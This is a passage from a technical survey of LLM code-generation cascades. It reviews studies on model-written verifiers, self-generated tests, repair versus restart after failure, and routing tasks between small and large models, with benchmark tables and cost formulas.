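Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested a broader kind of check. Given a task and its environment, an agent writes a program that must pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. Across 222 tasks, 19 models' checks accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 per cent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 per cent of invalid ones. But only 47 of those tasks involve code changes. The rest concern things like calling the right tool or changing a customer's order. On the code tasks alone, the models differed much more:

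| Model | Valid code changes accepted | Invalid code changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Average of all 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The remaining 59.8 per cent of valid changes on the bottom line were not all rejected, because Yin and colleagues also counted a case against the model, in both columns, if a check crashed, timed out or was missing. A cascade that treats a crash or timeout as a failure would escalate the task, just as it would after a rejection.

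A check that rejects every solution scores 100 per cent in the right-hand column, so high figures there don't by themselves show that a check is good. In the records of nine models, covering all three kinds of task, 88 to 96 per cent of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution they tested. These false rejections are concentrated in certain tasks, where a cascade would call the large model whatever the small one wrote.

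As a rough estimate, suppose the small model is right on 70 per cent of tasks. A perfect check would escalate only the other 30 per cent to the larger model. The cascade would escalate about 44 per cent with GPT-6 Astra's rates from the table, and about 69 per cent with the average model's rates. A small model is more likely to resemble the average than Astra.

Yin and colleagues also read some of the faulty checks to find out what had gone wrong. For a bug in Django, a Python web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task didn't forbid such changes and the correct fix included one. Astra had tried the check on its own fix, which edited a different file, so the check seemed to work. The check then rejected all four valid solutions.

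### When the code and the tests share a misreading

The wrong solutions in *VerifierBench* came from the benchmark's builders, not from the model that wrote the check. In a self-testing cascade, the same model usually writes both the code and the tests, so a misreading of the task can make both wrong in the same way.

In one example from the CodeT paper, the task was to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last numbers was odd, and in descending order if it was even. Four solutions that wrongly added up the whole list passed the same 138 assertions, for a score of 552 (4 × 138), while three correct solutions passed 158 and scored 474 (3 × 158). CodeT chose the misreading because more programs agreed on it, even though the correct solutions passed more tests.

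On 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the Codex model in that example had written a correct solution, but CodeT ranked another group first. The paper attributes about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous problem descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

CodeT depends on wrong programs being varied, but later evidence suggests that model-written ones often fail in similar ways. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared which official tests different wrong programs passed and failed on 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern, most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8. Programs written by people varied much more. If a model tends to repeat its mistakes, five matching solutions are weaker evidence than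 they appear.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how often code passes self-generated tests and official tests. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40 per cent more often than on the official tests. When the model supplied only the inputs, and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5 per cent. This suggests that most of the inflation comes from wrong expected outputs that match wrong code. Some of it may come from the inputs, because in the second case the model generated them with a program, which can produce longer and more varied inputs than a model would write by hand.

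A model's tests catch fewer faults when it has already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, leaving out those that crashed and those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. They counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, caught about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation.

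Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not close the gap. The number of tests and the share of lines they ran did not explain it either. The tests often used an input on which the faulty program failed, but the expected output was wrong too. Adding the task description made little difference once the model had seen the code, which suggests that it worked out the expected outputs mainly from the code.

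A cascade can avoid this problem with little extra work by generating the tests in a separate conversation, as CodeT does. That doesn't help if the model misreads the same sentence again, and even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. One possible remedy, discussed later, is to have a different model write the tests.

Cuadron and Gupta found signs of the same weakness in models from 2026. They had ten models review finished code, including some of their own, without naming the author. Three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong code but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models' wrong code. Some of this gap reflects general leniency towards their own code, because they also rejected less of it when it was correct. The reviewers also wrote tests. When each reviewer got a wrong version and a correct version of the same change, the wrong one failed its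 tests and the correct one passed them in only 2 to 13 per cent of cases. The mistakes were hard to catch, since the agents that made them had already submitted the work as finished, usually after running their own tests.

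## After a failure, should the system repair, retry or escalate?

After a failure, the system can repair, retry or escalate. To repair, it shows the small model the failed program and the error and asks for a corrected version. To retry, it asks the small model for a new program without showing it the old one. To escalate, it gives the task to the large model. A cascade that escalates after every failure uses only the pass or fail result, but a failed run often also produces an error message that could help with a repair. The small model is also cheap enough that another attempt may be worth paying for before escalating.

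### What a failed run reveals

Some failures are much more informative than others. In the earlier task of finding the largest number that a list of digits can form, if the function contains a misspelt variable, Python's error message gives the line and the unknown name, so the correction is nearly obvious. If the function returns 3 instead of 321, the test report gives the input and both outputs but not the reason they differ. If the function tries every ordering of the digits, it is correct but runs out of time on a long list. It needs a different algorithm, but the timeout doesn't show whether the program was slow or stuck in a loop.

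In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models this kind of feedback on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. After a crash or compile error, the model received the error text. After a wrong answer, it received the failing test with the expected and actual outputs. After a timeout, it received only an instruction to make the algorithm faster. The models fixed syntax errors and crashes far more readily than faulty logic or slow algorithms. One explanation, from *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, is that a compile error is usually an oversight, while a timeout means the model hasn't found a good enough algorithm.

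A detailed message can still lead a model away from the fault. In an example from *FeedbackEval* (2025), a program passed one argument too many to a function. The traceback, Python's report of where an error occurred, identified the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. A static checker, which inspects code without running it, reported only unused arguments, and the repair based on that report failed.

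### Does the message help, or just the extra attempt?

Repair uses model calls that could have generated new programs. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) therefore compared it with generating the same total number of programs from scratch. On APPS, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Varied first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of the same program.

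The model's poor explanations of its own mistakes limited its repairs. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6 per cent of the time with these explanations and 33.3 per cent with its own. Weaker models also did better when a stronger model wrote the explanation, although the comparison did not account for the stronger model's higher price.

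McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, tested repair with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, all running on a laptop. One model wrote a program, and the system ran it on the benchmark's own tests. If it failed, a repair model received the task, the program and the traceback, and wrote a new version. The loop stopped when the tests passed or after three repairs. With Llama 3.2 3B in both roles, the share of problems solved rose from 46.7 to 57.3 per cent on HumanEval and from 59.9 to 67.0 per cent on MBPP. A 1.5-billion-parameter writer paired with the same 3-billion-parameter repairer did equally well. An automated search for more elaborate pipelines found nothing clearly better than this simple loop.

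Repair rates varied with the type of error, and the ranges below cover the different pairings of models:

| Error | Repaired, HumanEval | Repaired, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| Invalid syntax (few cases) | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong type of value | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| Failed assertion, usually a wrong output | 4–24% | 7–35% |

McAndrews removed the stopping rule, so the repairer also revised programs that had already passed. In the general-purpose pipelines, the repairer broke 43 to 62 per cent of these programs, while a model specialised for code broke 14 per cent. A cascade with faulty tests could do similar damage, because it would send correct programs for repair whenever the tests wrongly rejected them.

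These results don't show that the error messages caused the improvement, because McAndrews compared up to four attempts with one. Models may avoid a misspelt name on a second attempt whether or not they see the message. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, added the missing comparison, using Qwen2.5-Coder models on MBPP+ with up to eight retries:

| Model size (parameters) | One attempt | Restart | Repair, told only that the code is wrong | Repair with test output |
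|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Repair with test output raised the smallest model's score 12.2 points above a single attempt, but restarting raised it 6.1 points more. Including the test output made no measurable difference at any model size, and restarting also used the fewest tokens. Verma attributes repair's lower score to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write it again. When models saw their failed program, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of restarts. The gap between repair and restarting shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from chance.

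More capable models seem to benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four repairs each. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The models repaired about 77 per cent of name errors and about 45 per cent of failed assertions, well above the rates for McAndrews's smaller models. In a separate comparison by token use, repair compared more favourably with fresh attempts as models grew more capable.

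The content of the feedback a model gets after a failure may matter less than expected. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o faulty programs and one chance to fix each. It fixed 60.4 per cent with test output and 57.5 per cent when told only that the code was wrong. Nearly all of the difference came from functions taken from real projects, where the rates were 42.1 and 35.7 per cent. On HumanEval, GPT-4o did as well without the test output as with it. Many of the bugs were artificial, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

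A restart can include advice for the model. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm. The model recovered from 68.3 per cent of 252 failures with plain restarts, and from 85.3 per cent when the restart included a short instruction chosen to match the error, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. Instructions taken from a different kind of failure worked just as well (86.1 per cent), so the benefit apparently came from general advice about the task, which a developer could put in the first request. But on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, an instruction to grasp objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5 to 82.5 per cent.

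A few retries are probably enough, whichever kind a system uses. Arimbur found that two repairs produced 76 to 95 per cent of the gain from four. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes switching from repairs to a restart once repeated repairs have lost most of their effect. Every further attempt also gives wrong code another chance to pass the tests.

### CodeRescue: choosing separately for each failure

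He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CodeRescue*, trained a router to choose among the three options after each failure. The small model, GPT-5.4-nano, attempted about 27,300 problems from five benchmarks, ranging from interview questions to programming contests. The large model was GPT-5.4. After each failure, the researchers tried all three options and scored each result with the benchmark's judge program. Their restart asks for a new plan and, unlike Verma's, includes the error output.

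The router is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It receives the problem, the verdict (such as a wrong answer or a timeout), the error output, and labels for the problem's source, difficulty and type of algorithm, but not the failed code. Its training data marks the cheapest option that worked as the correct choice, so if both repair and escalation succeeded, the correct choice is repair.

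The router gives each option a score between 0 and 1, and the three scores add up to 1. The system then subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the option with the highest result:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_a \{ s(a) - \lambda\, c(a) \}$$

Here $s(a)$ is the score of option $a$, $c(a)$ is its cost and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose the scores are 0.25 for repair, 0.30 for restart and 0.45 for escalation, and the costs are 1.24, 1.59 and 7.22 thousandths of a dollar. With $\lambda$ = 0, the system escalates. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, subtracting $\lambda c(a)$ from each score gives 0.19, 0.22 and 0.09, so the system restarts.

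A method called conformal risk control turns a budget into a value of $\lambda$. The researchers set aside 360 failures that the router had not trained on and calculated the average cost at each value of $\lambda$ that would change a decision. To leave a margin for bad luck, they added one imaginary failure with the highest possible cost. They then chose the smallest $\lambda$ that kept the average within the budget $B$:

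$$\frac{n\,\hat{C}(\lambda) + c_{\max}}{n+1} \le B$$

where $n$ is 360, $\hat{C}(\lambda)$ is the average cost on those failures and $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. If the budget changes, the system can look up a new $\lambda$ without retraining the router. As long as future failures come from the same mix as the 360, their expected cost stays within the budget. That expectation also averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still lead to overspending. The guarantee doesn't cover how many problems the system solves.

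Another 360 failures served as the test. The costs below leave out the router itself, which ran locally.

| Policy after a failure | Solved | Cost per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| Always restart | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| Router on a tight budget | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| Router with no cost penalty | 81.7% | $5.51 |

On the tight budget, the router solved slightly more than always escalating, at 35 per cent of the cost. A simpler system that chose only between cheap recovery and escalation solved 63.6 per cent at a similar cost. General-purpose models did badly as routers without special training. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only matched a policy of always restarting.

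The router can beat the large model because the large model doesn't solve everything the small one can. Across the calibration and test failures combined, only repair or restart with the small model worked for 28 per cent, only escalation worked for 45 per cent, and both worked for 27 per cent. Some of the 28 per cent may be luck, since the small model had two chances at each problem and the large model had one.

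### How far the CodeRescue result reaches

Those three shares add up to 100 per cent because the test set contains only failures that at least one option solved. GPT-5.4-nano solved roughly half of the 27,300 problems at the first attempt. On about 30 per cent, it failed and no option worked. The remaining 20 per cent or so supplied all the training, calibration and test problems. The data therefore leave out about three in five failures, and every solve rate in the table is about two and a half times what it would be over all failures. Always escalating would solve about 27 per cent of all failures, and the router with no cost penalty would solve about 33 per cent.

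A deployed system can't remove the hopeless cases beforehand. The router wasn't trained on them and has no option to stop, so the cost of handling them is unknown. The cost guarantee doesn't cover unfiltered failures either, because the calibration failures went through the same filter. An operator could easily fix this by calibrating on unfiltered failures, which doesn't require knowing which option solves them.

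The filtering also hides how well the system would do with a much simpler policy of repairing first, restarting if that fails, and escalating if the restart fails too. On this test set, that policy would solve every problem by construction. At the average prices in the table, it would cost about 1.24 + 0.725 × 1.59 + 0.45 × 7.22 = $5.64 per 1,000 failures, almost the same as the router that solved 81.7 per cent. Over all failures, including the hopeless ones, it would cost about $8.30 and solve about 40 per cent, compared with $7.22 and 27 per cent for always escalating. These are rough estimates, and the costs would be higher if hard problems cost more than average, as they did in Berlanga's experiments. Still, a router that makes a single choice needs to beat this sequence, and He and colleagues don't report that comparison.

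Both the router and the sequence depend on the benchmark's judge, which detects the first failure and scores the recovery. A deployed system would have only its visible or self-generated tests, so the router would miss wrong programs that passed those tests and receive correct programs that failed them. User requests also lack labels for source, difficulty and algorithm, and removing those labels in a lighter version of the training lowered the solve rate from 69.7 to 65.6 per cent.

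The size of the router's advantage is uncertain too. The paper's main results give 81.7 per cent for the router with no cost penalty, but a comparison of training methods gives 70.0 per cent for what appears to be the same router on the same test set. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At 70.0 per cent, the router would do only slightly better than always escalating.

In a smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order of the two cheaper options was reversed, with repairing ahead of restarting. Of 229 failures, always repairing solved 76.0 per cent and always restarting solved 65.1 per cent. Always escalating solved 82.1 per cent, while the router with no cost penalty solved 79.5 per cent at about a fifth of the cost of escalation. Whether repairing or restarting works better evidently depends on the small model, so an operator would have to test both on the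 model in use.

### Asking the large model for a plan

In PaT (Planning-after-Trial), the large model mostly plans instead of writing the whole program. The small model first writes five candidate programs, and the system calls the large model only if all five fail. The small model then writes each helper function in the plan the same way, with further plans if necessary, up to three levels deep. If the assembled program still fails but passes more tests than before, the large model plans again and can reuse the helpers that worked. If it passes no more tests than before, the system stops and returns the earlier program.

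Yoon and colleagues report a 69 per cent saving from pairing an 8-billion-parameter writer with a 32-billion-parameter planner instead of using the larger model in both roles. Comparing the pair with the smaller model in both roles better shows what the larger planner adds. With the larger planner, average accuracy rises from 85.58 to 87.39 per cent, and the cost rises by about a quarter.

The saving depends on the small model being good enough. A very weak one fails often and needs many plans, while a strong one makes every first attempt expensive. In a simplified cost analysis, Yoon and colleagues show that for very complex tasks the mixed pair is cheaper when

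$$D < \frac{c_L - c_s}{1/p_s - 1/p_L}$$

where $D$ is the planning cost per subproblem, $c_L$ and $c_s$ are the large and small models' costs per unit of work, and $p_L$ and $p_s$ are the hardest problems each can solve in one attempt. As $p_s$ falls, the right-hand side shrinks, so planning has to be cheaper to be worthwhile. The analysis assumes that every plan divides a problem into equal, independent parts, which real programs often don't allow.

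The tests also need to be reliable. PaT's self-generated tests were all correct for 56 to 70 per cent of HumanEval problems, depending on the model. On the other problems, a correct program can fail an incorrect test and trigger an unnecessary plan.

PaT costs much more on harder problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, it cost 4.9 times as much as a single attempt on the short Python problems and 17.9 times as much on xCodeEval, a set of competition problems, where it raised the share solved from 18.4 to 34.2 per cent. Yoon and colleagues tested the mixed pairs only on the short problems, so the 69 per cent saving may not hold for harder ones.

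## Is it better to run the code first or to choose the model in advance?

A cascade runs the small model's program before deciding whether to use the larger model, so it has evidence about that particular program. The small model may solve one task and fail a very similar one because it misinterpreted a word, and a router that uses only the task description can't predict that. In Berlanga's experiments, the gap between this kind of router and the hindsight oracle was almost three times the gap between the cascade and the oracle.

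However, the cascade runs the small model even on tasks that model cannot solve. In the earlier notation, the small model's attempts on escalated tasks and the cost of running code add an average of $e\,s + v$ per task. In the worked example, where the small model cost 1, running the code 0.1 and the large model 10, the cascade averaged 4.1 with 30 per cent of tasks escalating. An advance router that sent the same tasks to the large model would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. It would also need no tests or sandbox, and nobody would wait for two models in turn. But a real router makes mistakes, and these can easily cost more than the 0.4 saved.

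### What makes an escalation signal valuable

Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on LiveCodeBench and four other benchmarks, which covered maths, general knowledge and short factual questions. For each budget, he chose the models and thresholds that did best on half the questions, then measured them on the other half.

Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average, and by 4.7 to 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, including all of those on LiveCodeBench, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Longer cascades have more settings to tune, so they can fit the tuning questions too closely, but this doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement. When Bouchard tuned and scored on the same questions, a third model still added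 at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

He also derived a formula for how much a signal improves on escalating the same share of tasks at random. It uses AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, is

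$$p_1(1-p_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - p_2(1-p_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies of the small and large models. $A_1$ is the AUROC of the signal for the small model's answers, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of the same signal for the large model's answers.

Suppose the small model is right on 60 per cent of tasks, the large one is right on 80 per cent, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the signal doesn't predict the large model's failures at all, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 points. If it predicts them as well as it predicts the small model's, $A_2$ is 0.8 and the gain drops to 2.4 points. A signal is therefore most useful when it detects failures specific to the small model. If it only detects tasks that are hard for every model, the cascade escalates many tasks that the large model can't solve either.

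Bouchard tested this with simulated signals that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model. On LiveCodeBench, signals that reflected only the model's own success beat random escalation by 5.3 points. Signals that relied as heavily as possible on shared difficulty did slightly worse than random. A third model was worthwhile on four of the five benchmarks with the first kind of signal and on none with the second.

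Bouchard's real signals came from token probabilities and learned predictors, so applying his result to execution is an inference. Berlanga's counts allow a rough check. With ties counted as half, passing or failing the base tests on MBPP+ predicts the small model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 and Sonnet's with 0.66. On HumanEval+ the figures are 0.85 and 0.58. The tests therefore mainly detected the small model's own failures. Shared difficulty also played a part, because Sonnet solved 57 per cent of the MBPP+ tasks that escalated and 88 per cent of those that didn't. These figures somewhat overstate how well the tests predict correctness, because the base tests also counted towards the final score.

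An earlier version of Bouchard's paper reported that choosing the model in advance with a router beat the best cascade on four of the five datasets. The main text of the current version makes no such comparison and warns that adaptive routing may behave differently from the cascades it covers. The findings about two and three models are unaffected, but the router result is weak support for choosing in advance. It also concerns cascades that didn't base their decisions on running code.

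### When the deciding tests are hidden

Bug reports in real projects rarely come with a test for the fix. Developers usually write that test along with the fix, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench hide it from the system. Existing tests can only show that a change has broken something else. An attempt can also take dozens of steps, so a failed one wastes more time than a failed attempt at a Python exercise.

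Gandhi and colleagues tested what happens with almost no signal for deciding when to use the larger model, running models from 2024 and 2025 on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. They call the lax format check described earlier "Weak LM First". "Strong LM First" reverses the order, and the small model only fixes the large one's formatting. The table shows the share of issues solved and the total cost for all 300.

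| Large and small model | Small alone | "Weak LM First" | "Strong LM First" | Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.7%, $3.84 | 19.3%, $16.15 | 26.3%, $22.26 | 33.7%, $46.22 |
| o3-mini, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.3%, $7.02 | 20.7%, $8.96 | 33.0%, $27.74 | 33.7%, $46.22 |
| o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 15.3%, $4.53 | 15.3%, $6.06 | 41.7%, $25.34 | 45.3%, $33.33 |

The 7-billion-parameter model often got the format wrong, so the cascade escalated 62 per cent of its issues and the solve rate quadrupled. The 32-billion-parameter model usually got the format right, so the cascade escalated only 12 per cent of its issues and solved almost no additional ones, although about four in five of the small model's patches were wrong.

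With o3-mini or a Qwen model as the small model, "Weak LM First" became affordable at $8 to $16, depending on the model, and was the best strategy or tied for best from there up to about $21. For about $21, a single attempt by o3-mini on every issue solved 26.3 per cent. With the two larger Qwen models, "Strong LM First" overtook it at $25 to $28. With GPT-4o-mini as the small model, "Weak LM First" did no better than cheaper strategies.

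Choosing the model in advance did not work well here either. Gandhi and colleagues had a model read each issue and the relevant code, then label the issue simple or complex. With GPT-4o-mini choosing between itself and o4-mini, the system solved 24.0 per cent of the issues for $17.90. Giving o4-mini one attempt at a random 70 per cent of the issues, and GPT-4o-mini the rest, would solve about 31 per cent for the same money. Letting o4-mini choose was worse still, at 21.3 per cent for $36.34.

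A system can also look for evidence partway through an attempt. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the small model works for up to four turns, reading files and running commands. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained on past attempts, then reads the issue and those turns and estimates the chance that the small model will succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the small model continues. Otherwise the large model starts again from the original issue, partly because seeing the small model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes.

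Son and colleagues prove that the extra information can't make an ideal decision-maker's choices worse. The proof doesn't cover imperfect decision-makers or include the cost of the extra turns, so they also ran experiments. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini alone solved 55.6 per cent for $16.60, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4 per cent for $22.60, and Gemini 3 Pro, the large model, solved 70.4 per cent for $391.30.

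*SWE-Router* compares routers by plotting solve rate against cost at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve. It scales the plot so that the small model alone sits at the bottom left and the large model alone at the top right. Random choices would follow the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it (the paper gives it as 0). With GPT-5 mini as the small model, the best router that read only the issue scored 0.565, while the paper's own router scored 0.702 after one turn and 0.709 after four. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the score rose from 0.627 to 0.780 after two turns.

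These scores come from only 100 held-out issues, and the reason for the improvement is unclear. The extra turns did not make the estimates better at predicting whether the small model would succeed, since their AUROC stayed at about 0.6. One possible explanation, based on Bouchard's formula, is that the router got better at identifying issues where the large model would help, but the improvement could also be due to chance.

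At these prices, an average attempt by GPT-5 mini costs about 4 per cent as much as one by Gemini 3 Pro. Stopping the small model early therefore saves time but very little money. If time doesn't matter, the system could let the small model finish and judge the complete patch, but Son and colleagues don't test that option.

### Exploring first

The large model in *SWE-Router* discards the small model's work. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead passes on what a small model learns. Its 7-billion-parameter explorer searches the repository, then writes roughly a page of notes listing the relevant files, the dead ends and a test meant to reproduce the bug. The system reruns that test on the unrepaired code and removes it from the notes if it doesn't fail. A router then goes through four models from cheapest to most expensive and picks the first with an estimated chance of success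 of at least 30 per cent.

The explorer claimed to have reproduced the bug in 249 of 266 cases, but only 50 of those claims were correct. In 174 cases, the test passed on the unrepaired code. Running code was useful here even though the results weren't used to choose a model.

NS and colleagues evaluated the system on all 266 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, with a limit of 50 model calls and $2 per attempt:

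| System | Issues solved | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 158 | $1.274 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 139 | $1.091 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 149 | $0.190 |
| Kimi K2.5 with the notes, no router | 159 | $0.227 |
| Full system | 159 | $0.230 |

The full system matched Opus at about a fifth of the cost per solved issue, but the router contributed nothing. It sent 263 of the 266 issues to Kimi, and sending every issue there gave the same result. Most of the saving comes from using Kimi, which is cheap and nearly as good as Opus. The notes may account for the ten extra issues, but a difference that small could be chance. In a separate test on 99 recent bugs, the notes raised the average solve rate of four models by 1.8 points, which could also be chance.

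On those 99 bugs, exploration barely improved the choice of model. A router that read only the task description cut the cost by 30.5 per cent while matching the best model's solve rate. Adding the explorer's internal activations raised the saving to 34.3 per cent, though not consistently across subsets of the data. Adding the text of the notes lowered the saving to 8.0 per cent.

Before building the system, NS and colleagues also tested several learned routers by replaying published results from three repository benchmarks. No router reliably beat using the strongest model for everything, because that model solved 94, 91 and 77 per cent of the tasks that the weaker models could solve on the three benchmarks. Routing could therefore save money but had little room to raise accuracy.

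### How well learned choices transfer to new tasks

A router trained on past results depends on future tasks resembling those in its training data. The 100 issues on which *SWE-Router* did well came from the same benchmark as 400 issues in its training data. Son and colleagues also tested the router on SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs, using repositories absent from training. With GPT-5 mini as the small model, reading the first few turns lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. With DeepSeek-V3.2, reading them made almost no difference.

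Even the ranking of the models can change from one set of tasks to another. In public results on other programming languages, NS and colleagues found GPT-5.2 last of their four models and Claude Opus 4.6 a close second. On 100 recent Python bugs, GPT-5.2 came first and Opus last. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus was again ahead of GPT-5.2, by 7 points.

One remedy is to keep learning while the system is in use. ACRouter, the system in *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), chooses one of eight models before any code exists, then runs the code that model writes and stores the outcome. For each new task, it looks up the ten most similar past tasks and combines their outcomes with the output of a small trained model. Running the code therefore improves the choice of model for later tasks, but it can't help with the current one.

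To test it, Zhou and colleagues assembled CodeRouterBench, which has about 10,000 tasks with recorded results from all eight models. Most are short tasks of nine types, the only ones the routers trained on. A separate set of repository tasks measures how well the routers handle unfamiliar work.

| Policy | Short tasks: average score, total cost | Repository tasks: share solved, total cost |
|---|---|---|
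| Claude Opus 4.6 for everything | 43.8%, $34.02 | 57.1%, $89.28 |
| Random choice | 38.8%, $15.64 | 31.3%, $36.76 |
| Best model for each type of task | 47.5%, $12.89 | Not applicable |
| Simple classifier reading the description | 47.3%, $7.54 | 19.6%, $16.79 |
| ACRouter | 50.0%, $13.21 | 62.5%, $52.97 |

On the short tasks, the simple classifier beat Opus at less than a quarter of the cost. No single model was best at everything, so choosing a model for each task could improve results. But on repository tasks the classifier did worse than random choice. It had learned from tasks where cheaper models often did well, and most of those models solved few repository tasks.

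ACRouter did best in both columns, but a later run of GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0 per cent of the repository tasks for $41.04. The comparison is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report 176 tasks, while the earlier percentages only give whole numbers of tasks if the set had 112. Still, an operator may gain more by finding one good model than by training a router. The study doesn't compare ACRouter with a cascade, so it can't show whether learning from past runs is better than running the current program before accepting it.

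### Conditions that favour each approach

The price gap and the escalation rate determine how much choosing the model in advance could save. This table gives the average cost per task, excluding the cost of running code, as a fraction of the cost of always using the large model. The perfect router sends a task straight to the large model exactly when the cascade would have escalated it.

| Price of large model relative to small | Escalation rate | Cascade | Perfect advance router |
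|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 30% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 times | 70% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 10 times | 30% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10 times | 70% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 times | 30% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 times | 70% | 1.20 | 0.85 |

If the large model costs a hundred times as much as the small one, even a perfect router saves only about 1 per cent compared with the cascade, so running the code first makes sense. If the large model costs only twice as much and most tasks escalate, choosing in advance could save money, provided the router is accurate.

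The table assumes that the check works, which depends on the tests. Good visible tests favour running the code first, because they provide evidence that no task description contains. Tests that reject correct code make this approach less attractive, because they cause unnecessary escalations. At a tenfold price gap, the 69 per cent escalation rate estimated earlier for the average checks in *VerifierBench* would roughly double the cascade's cost. If the only available check is whether a patch has the right format, the results on SWE-bench Lite favour giving the large model the first attempt whenever the budget allows.

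When someone is waiting for the result, delay is a reason to choose the model in advance, because a cascade can double the time per task, as the timeout cascade did on repository issues.

A system can also combine the two approaches by using an advance router only to skip attempts that are very unlikely to succeed. Trying the small model first costs $s + v$ and saves $b$ if its code is right and passes the check, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above $(s + v)/b$, which is 11 per cent in the worked example. The small model in the timeout cascade solved 62 per cent of the easy issues and 2 per cent of the hard ones, so at the worked example's prices, a router that could identify the hard issues should send them straight to the large model.

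## What do a pass and a failure prove?

A test shows only whether a program gave the expected output on particular inputs in a particular environment. Suppose a function returns 321 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. This result counts in the function's favour only if 321 is the right answer. Even then, the function is correct only if it also handles every other list a user might supply.

### Why a pass falls short of correctness

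Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

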